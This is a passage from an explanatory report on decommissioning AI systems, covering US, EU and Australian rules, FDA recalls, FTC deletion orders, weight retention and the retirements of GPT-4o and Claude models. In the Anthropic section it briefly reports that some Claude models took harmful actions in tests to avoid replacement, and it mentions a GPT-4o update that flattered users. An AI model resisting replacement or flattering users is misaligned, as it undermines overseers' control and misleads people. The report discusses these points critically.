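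Only five high-impact uses in the table count as retired or moved back, and FedScoop doesn't link any of them to a measured loss of accuracy. A State Department spokesperson said the department had decommissioned nothing, although its inventory listed a retired use. The rule may have had a larger effect by making agencies test and document the systems they kept, but a completed form doesn't show how good the testing was.

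According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies had retired roughly 9% of about 3,600 reported uses, or around 325. That count includes systems retired for any reason. It comes from the 2025 inventory, so it doesn't measure the effect of the 2026 deadline.

An agency can also avoid the stop rule by deciding that a use isn't high-impact. Homeland Security did this for a few uses when it updated its inventory months after the deadline, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. For one, a tool that checks travellers' identity, its border agency gave no justification and deleted the risk information it had entered. For another, a search function for visa data, the department said the output wasn't a principal basis for any decision.

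That can be a legitimate reason, but it is hard to check from outside. An officer who always follows a tool's suggestion may still describe it as one input among many. Under M-25-21, AI for pre-employment screening is presumed to be high-impact if it is a principal basis for the decision. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes advice from the government's personnel office that AI that helps evaluate applicants is probably not high-impact. In September 2026, the Small Business Administration's inspector general called for the agency to classify its high-impact uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

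### Recalls of medical devices

The FDA regulates many AI tools for diagnosis as medical devices. Manufacturers carry out most recalls voluntarily. If the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, it orders the manufacturer to stop distributing the device and tell users to stop using it. It can then require a recall after giving the manufacturer a chance to be heard.

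In the US, a recall can mean correcting a product as well as removing it, so a manufacturer that fixes faulty software through an online update may be carrying out a recall while hospitals keep using the device. Recall figures therefore can't show how often AI devices are taken out of use.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by late 2024. Sixty of them, or about 6%, had been recalled, in 182 events. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delay or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had not undergone a clinical trial.

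The early recalls suggest that many faults were present from the start, and better testing might have found them. But an AI-enabled device can be an entire scanner, so a recall may concern a part unrelated to the AI. The low share of recalled devices isn't good evidence against a slow decline in performance, because hospitals more readily report a device that gives an absurd reading than one that misses slightly more fractures each year.

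### Limits on updates, agreed in advance

The FDA's 2019 proposal for learning software, which Feng, Emerson and Simon tested in simulations, developed into a law that Congress passed in December 2022. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test them and what effects they could have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without submitting a new application for each one.

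Suppose the plan for a model that finds fractures in X-rays allows retraining on images from new scanners. Each update must find at least 92% of the fractures in a fixed test set and score no more than two percentage points below the authorised version. If the authorised version found 95%, an update that finds 92.5% meets the 92% minimum but scores 2.5 points lower, so the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

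The law also protects against bio-creep between products. A company that seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an older one must compare it with the older device as it was before any changes under the older device's plan. Within a single product, the protection depends on whether the plan requires updates to be compared with a fixed version.

These plans mainly govern updates, so a model whose performance declines while its software stays the same may never reach one of their limits. But the FDA can require a plan to include notification if the device doesn't work as intended.

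### When a model must be deleted because of its data

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete models because of how they obtained the data. In 2021, it settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required the company to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. In 2022, a settlement over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, also required the deletion of algorithms built on data collected without parental consent.

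A model trained on data the company had no legal right to use may have to be withdrawn even if it works perfectly, because keeping it would let the company profit from the violation. Rolling back to an earlier version doesn't help if that version was trained on the same data, and neither does repairing the software. The company has to train a new model on lawful data. Operators should therefore record which data each stored version was trained on, and keep at least one fallback that doesn't depend on data of doubtful origin.

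Poor performance can lead to an FTC order too, though the case is harder to make. In December 2023, the FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition that wrongly matched thousands of customers to people suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. According to the FTC, the company hadn't properly tested the system or monitored its errors. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and the models built from them. If the company later uses a similar system, it must stop whenever it can't control the risks.

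To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC must establish that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. A rise in errors from 5% to 7% might not meet that test, particularly if the system still does better than people.

### How the powers compare

| Power | Evidence needed | Speed | Who must prove the case | Can slow decline meet the test? |
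|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | A breach, or a risk despite compliance | Evaluation without a time limit, then usually up to 15 working days | The authority, using documents the provider must keep | Yes, but the Act sets no figure |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Withdrawal must be "necessary and appropriate" | No fixed limit | The Commission | Probably only if it breaches a duty or creates a systemic risk |
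| M-25-21 | A missing practice, or inadequate performance | A fixed deadline for the practices, none for declining performance | The agency that uses the AI | Yes, but the agency sets the level |
| FDA recall order | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Fast in an emergency, but most recalls are voluntary | The FDA | Only once serious harm is likely |
| FTC order | An unfair or deceptive practice | Often years after the conduct | The FTC, unless the company settles | Rarely |

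The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is uncertain, as it usually is when a model's performance declines slowly. Suppose the law forbids error rates above 7%, and an audit of 1,000 of the insurer's claims finds errors in 6%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.5% to 7.5%, so neither the regulator nor the insurer can prove whether the model breaks the limit. If the regulator bears the burden, the model stays in use, but if the insurer bears it, the insurer has to stop using the model or pay for a larger audit. It makes sense for the insurer to bear at least part of the burden, because it holds the data and can collect more.

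M-25-21 requires an agency to stop using an AI system if it can't document the minimum practices, but the agency judges its own documents. Under the AI Act, that judgement belongs to an outside authority, which must first find the problem.

### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case judgement?

The argument for fixed legal thresholds is strongest when a system gets worse slowly. Without a threshold, a regulator can always wait for more evidence, as can an operator who hasn't set a trigger for acting. Thresholds also hold competitors to the same standard and let companies know in advance what they must measure. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed that a company can't prepare for a test it doesn't know.

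A single threshold for withdrawal rarely suits every use. A 7% error rate may be excellent for hard fraud cases and terrible for routine payments, and the rate can rise just because the mix of cases has changed. A company could also meet its target by refusing difficult cases, or avoid the rule by reclassifying the system, as agencies can under M-25-21. A strict threshold could force a hospital to replace a weakened model with a fallback that misses more patients. Case-by-case judgement can allow for all of this, but it takes time and expert staff, and a regulator with few experts will mostly respond to scandals.

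One compromise, modelled on change control plans, is for the company to propose limits for its own system and a regulator to approve them before release. Neither could then change them quietly. If the limits covered declining performance as well as updates, they could require an investigation when performance fell to one level and suspension when it fell to a lower one, unless the company showed that its fallback would do more harm. The company would still have a reason to propose lenient limits, so the regulator would need enough expertise to reject them. Someone independent of the company should also check the measurements, because a fixed limit achieves little if the company can choose which cases to count.

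## What does shutting an AI system down for good involve?

Whether an owner retires a system or a regulator orders its withdrawal, somebody has to take it apart without breaking the work that depends on it. When the hospital replaces its ranking model with the new bedside monitors, the old model still works, so staff can take one step at a time and pause if something goes wrong:

| Weeks | What the hospital does | Condition for going on |
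|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Lists every person and program that uses the scores, and every source of data | Each has a named owner |
| 5–12 | Runs the monitors' ranking beside the old one | The new ranking catches at least 70% of deteriorating patients |
| 13–24 | Gives notice and asks each user to test a replacement | Every owner confirms that the replacement works |
| 25–28 | Switches off the old ranking on two of 12 wards, then six, then all | A week passes at each stage without a serious problem |
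| 29 | Suspends passwords and access keys | Nothing else stops working |
| 30–32 | Archives the records and the model, and reruns 20 old cases | The archived model gives the original scores |
| From 33 | Erases what it no longer needs, and logs any program that still calls the model | 13 months pass without a call |

The list of dependencies has to include both what the system relies on and what relies on it. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a textbook chapter on AI that processes personal data, calls these upstream dependencies, such as data feeds, and downstream dependencies, such as dashboards. It gives an example in which customers still get false alarms from a retired fraud model because somebody left one interface on.

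Access logs show most programs that call the model, but only if the logs go back far enough. A report that runs once a quarter has about a one-in-three chance of appearing in 30 days of logs, and an annual report has about a one-in-12 chance. Logs also don't show where people copy the model's output by hand. The bed managers copy scores from a screen into their staffing spreadsheet, so the hospital will learn about the spreadsheet only by asking.

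Each user may need a different replacement. The nurses can switch to the monitors' ranking, but if the monitors show only red, amber or green, the spreadsheet can't use their output. The length of notice depends on the user who takes longest to switch. If the hospital needs 75 days to change a staffing contract, 60 days' notice is too short.

Switching the system off in stages also reveals users missing from the list while the hospital can still restore the service in minutes. Suspending access keys before deleting them has the same advantage. One set of keys lets other programs call the model, and another lets the model's own account read patient records. If the hospital forgets to disable that account, an attacker could use it for a long time before anyone noticed.

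After the shutdown, the hospital should make the model's old address return an error and log the source of each request. It shouldn't give the address to a new system, because a forgotten program might then send that system requests meant for the old one. Knight Capital caused a similar confusion by reusing an old software flag.

### What Australian agencies must do, and what they should do

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) covers much of this sequence. To meet the standard, an agency has to satisfy every "required" criterion, and it should also satisfy the "recommended" ones.

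| Part of the standard | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Statement 36: rollout and rollback | Should | Plan rollouts and rollbacks, shift traffic between versions, check a service's health before sending it traffic, and be able to return to the last stable version |
| Statement 40: decommissioning plan | Must | Define what will be shut down or reused, analyse the impact, and tell people about the retirement |
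| Statement 41: shutdown | Must | Keep compliance records, disable computing resources used only by the system, and securely decommission or repurpose all its resources |
| Statement 42: documentation | Must | Complete the decommissioning record and update the agency's documents |

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 36* recommends automatic rollback for critical failures defined beforehand and leaves other failures to human judgement. Because this is only a recommendation, an agency can meet the standard without being able to roll back, although it must have a plan to keep critical systems running during disruptions. The advice is sensible for any agency that keeps a working earlier version, and it is hard to see why it is not required.

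The standard sets criteria that agencies "must" meet, but the Digital Transformation Agency treats the notes under each criterion as guidance unless they say otherwise. For example, an agency must communicate a retirement, but telling users the date, the reasons and the alternatives is only guidance, as is wiping servers. When it released the standard, the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) encouraged agencies to begin applying it, though some of the required criteria reflect existing law.

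None of the seven required criteria for decommissioning mentions revoking credentials, reducing traffic in stages or checking for programs that still call the system, so an agency that follows only those criteria could miss all three steps. For AI agents, which carry out tasks using other software, an addendum from the Digital Transformation Agency says agencies should also shut down each agent's processes and deal with its memory, tools and logs. Since agencies must keep compliance records, they should archive any relevant logs before removing them.

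The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a playbook for its AI Risk Management Framework. Organisations may adopt as many or as few of the playbook's suggestions as they like. NIST is revising the framework and will then update the playbook.

NIST's playbook gives less detail than the Australian standard on switching off computers, but more on what to keep. NIST warns that indiscriminate deletion can increase an organisation's risk, because security or legal investigators may later need the system. It suggests a policy on where and how long to store retired models and anything needed to understand or run them, such as old predictions, processed inputs, usernames and passwords. An organisation can keep passwords and still revoke access if they open only the archived copy.

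NIST's advice on deactivation includes setting criteria for returning a repaired system to service. If a component can't be updated to meet them, the organisation should decommission and preserve it.

### Should the owner keep the weights?

Deleting a model's weights is the only step the hospital can't undo, so it should make that decision separately from the decision about when to switch the model off.

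Keeping a retired model's weights helps with investigations. If a family asks in two years why the model ranked a patient low, the hospital can rerun the case and change one reading at a time. A log would show only the score. The hospital can also use the old model as a fixed reference for judging later ones, and could return it to service if the monitors failed in their first winter. All of these uses require keeping the software that prepares the inputs as well.

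Deletion protects against theft and misuse. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, and staff could restart an old model for an untested purpose. Deletion also limits how long the hospital holds personal data. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* points out that a model may have memorised details about people in its training data. Unless the owner has checked that nobody can extract those details, the owner should protect the weights as carefully as the original records.

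Which concern matters most depends on the model. Theft is probably the main concern with a language model that could help attackers, while personal data matters more for a small hospital model. For a system that cut people's benefits, the need to investigate should usually come first.

The owner can reduce the risks of keeping a model by encrypting it and storing it offline, with the key divided between two people. To delete the model later, the owner destroys the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable. This doesn't work if somebody has kept an unencrypted copy or a spare key.

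The development team shouldn't decide alone what to keep and what to delete. It may want to keep everything in case it proves useful, or to erase evidence of its own mistakes. A senior manager should decide, after hearing from the people responsible for security, data protection and legal claims, and should record the reasons. If a regulator or court has ordered the owner to delete material or preserve evidence, the manager has to follow the order.

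The hospital should keep the model until the latest of three dates: the deadline for challenging its last decision, the end of any investigation, and the end of the replacement's trial period. Suppose the model ranks its last patient in June 2027, patients have six years to bring a claim, and nobody is investigating. The hospital then keeps the weights until June 2033 and deletes them unless somebody gives a new reason to keep them.

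A customer that uses a supplier's model over the internet doesn't have this choice because it never holds the weights. If the customer may have to explain old decisions, its contract should require the supplier to keep the exact version, or to rerun cases on request, for the same six years.

### The two removals of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but soon restored it for paying subscribers. In April, it had rolled back a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), users had objected strongly to the removal, and some had become attached to the model and its people-pleasing style. OpenAI (2026) says it restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as developing creative ideas, and because they preferred its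 warmth and way of talking.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. It said that newer models had better personalities, with warmth and enthusiasm that users could adjust, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% figure for daily GPT-4o use is weaker evidence than it seems. Out of every 100 million people who use ChatGPT in a day, it represents 100,000. OpenAI doesn't say whether the figure includes people without a subscription, who may not have been able to choose GPT-4o. If it does, and one user in 20 pays, then about 2% of paying users chose GPT-4o each day. The figure also doesn't measure how much any of them relied on the model.

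The second removal happened in stages. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that organisations could use GPT-4o in their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, seven weeks longer than individuals. Developers could still use it through the API, the service that lets other software call a model, so OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without decommissioning it.

The restoration also gave users about six months to compare GPT-4o with its successors. But people have little reason to prepare for a change without a date, and users had only 15 days after learning the date. A better notice would have come earlier and told users how long the replacement would be available. OpenAI had cited improvements in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as a reason for retiring GPT-4o, yet it removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than four weeks after removing GPT-4o.

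OpenAI moved existing conversations to newer models automatically. The notice should have explained plainly that a conversation would continue with a different model whose answers might feel different. For someone who used GPT-4o for companionship, that difference may matter more than any feature. OpenAI acknowledged that some users would find the loss frustrating, but its announcement offered them no particular support.

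People can become attached to a model that isn't good for them, and some users may have valued the flattery that OpenAI had tried to reduce. But abruptly ending even an unhealthy reliance on a model can hurt the person. A longer transition, reminders inside the conversation and advice on where to find help would have been appropriate whether or not the reliance was healthy. OpenAI's two statements don't report how the users fared afterwards, so they don't show whether the second removal did less harm than the first.

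Automatic replacement creates a different problem for businesses. If a supplier switches a hospital's program to a newer model, the program keeps running, but its results may be worse and nobody has tested them. Anthropic instead lets requests to a retired model fail, which stops the program but ensures that the hospital notices the change. For consequential decisions, a failed request is usually safer than an untested model, as long as the hospital has a fallback.

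### Anthropic's commitments on retired models

In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Customers can export a record of their usage, broken down by access key and model, to find programs that still need to change. Claude Opus 3 had 189 days' notice, but every notice since December 2025 has been 60 to 62 days, at or just above the promised minimum.

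In Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company also promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, it will interview it about its development and use, record any preferences it expresses about future models, and store the transcripts with a report. The company doesn't promise to act on those preferences. It gives four reasons for these measures:

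- In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other way to object.
- Some users value a particular model even after a better one appears.
- Researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones.
- Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason.

Only the last reason depends on whether a model has any welfare. If it does, keeping the weights instead of deleting them is a cheap precaution, because people in the future who understand model welfare better could run the model again.

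This argument is open to serious doubt. A language model learns from human writing, which is full of people who don't want to die, and its developer then trains it to answer in a certain way. It could therefore produce a convincing statement that it wants to continue without having any experience. Anthropic acknowledges that the interviews are imperfect and that their context can bias the answers. Even if a model has interests, it is unclear whether storing its weights serves them, since a stored model isn't running.

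The safety reason doesn't require an answer to these questions. If a model behaves worse when told that its replacement is final, making retirement less final might help. But the tests used fictional scenarios, and Anthropic reports no experiment showing that a promise to keep the weights changes the behaviour. Anthropic also recommends training models to accept shutdown, which deals with the problem more directly.

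Anthropic first tried the process on Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers were mostly neutral about its retirement but included requests for a standard interview and more help for users who valued particular models. Anthropic then wrote an interview protocol and published a support page.

Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it will keep the model available to paying users of its chat service, and to developers on request. It had also asked the model about its preferences. The answers included an interest in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic set up a weekly newsletter for essays generated by the model, planned to run for at least three months. Staff review the essays but don't edit them.

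The Decoder treated the newsletter as another sign of Anthropic humanising its models. A newsletter written in a retired model's voice may strengthen the attachment that makes retirement hard for users, and it provides little evidence about whether the model has experiences. Continued access is easier to justify because it benefits users and researchers whether or not the model has experiences.

Anthropic hasn't promised similar treatment for other models. By the start of December 2026, it had retired seven more, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November. Its list of retirements gives each model's date and replacement but no interview results or arrangements for continued access. Its commitment to keep model weights covers all seven, so Anthropic could bring them back.

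Anthropic says it doesn't keep every model available because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. A commenter on the post *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* doubted this because OpenAI seems to offer about 100 models. Another suggested running old models only occasionally, which would give researchers some access at a much lower cost. Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights also doesn't name anyone who would take them over if the company closed.

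### What remains after removal

Removing a system doesn't undo what it has already changed. Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *The Algorithmic Imprint* after an algorithm graded Britain's A-level exams, which largely determine university places. According to Georgia Tech, the exam regulator used the algorithm in 2020 because of the pandemic, and students protested against the results.

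The regulator then dropped the algorithm's grades and used teachers' assessments instead. But schools had prepared those assessments as input for the algorithm, and universities had already begun filling places based on the first results. One person quoted by Ehsan and colleagues felt that the algorithm's "ghost" had survived in the revised grades.

At the hospital and the insurer, three kinds of effects would remain:

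- **Past decisions.** A customer whose claim the insurer wrongly rejected still has no money after the model has gone.
- **Changed procedures.** The hospital dropped a nursing round because it trusted the ranking. Switching off the model doesn't bring the round back.
- **Data.** The insurer may have marked honest customers as suspicious and shared those marks with other companies. A new model trained on the same records could learn to suspect them too.

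Arkansas used an algorithm called RUGS to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. Johnson and colleagues describe a beneficiary who asked the state to turn it off and return to human assessment. The state abandoned the algorithm three years later, after a court ruled it invalid. A new assessment could only restore someone's hours from then on, so it couldn't make up for the care they had already missed.

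### Reopening old decisions

Reviewing every decision can take longer than the fault lasted. The insurer's alarm went off 45 days after the model's error rate rose from 5% to 7%. By then the model had decided 450,000 claims and got 31,500 of them wrong. If the insurer's 50 workers did nothing else and each reviewed 40 claims a day, they would need 225 working days to review all 450,000 claims.

A repaired model can narrow the search for the old model's errors. Suppose it is wrong on 5% of the same claims and disagrees with the old model on 10%, or 45,000. Since each claim is either approved or rejected, one of the two models must be right whenever they disagree. The old model is wrong on 27,000 of those 45,000 claims. Workers who reviewed only the disagreements would find 86% of the old model's errors in about 23 working days.

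The other 4,500 errors are claims that both models got wrong. Workers can check a random sample of the claims on which the models agree to estimate how many errors remain and look for patterns in them. If most of the errors involve one type of claim, the insurer should review all claims of that type. It should review rejected claims first, because those customers are waiting for money they need.

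This review is possible only if the insurer has kept the original inputs, the decisions, the model version that made each one and any later corrections. The insurer should therefore check for possible claims before erasing anything. It also needs reviewers who didn't build the model and who can overturn its decisions.

After finding an error, the insurer should contact the affected customers itself, since many won't know that a faulty model rejected their claim. It should pay what it owes with interest, reopen appeals whose deadline has passed, and ask any company that received a false suspicion to delete it. If the records needed to check a rejected claim are gone, it would be fair to give the customer the benefit of the doubt, because the insurer was responsible for keeping them.
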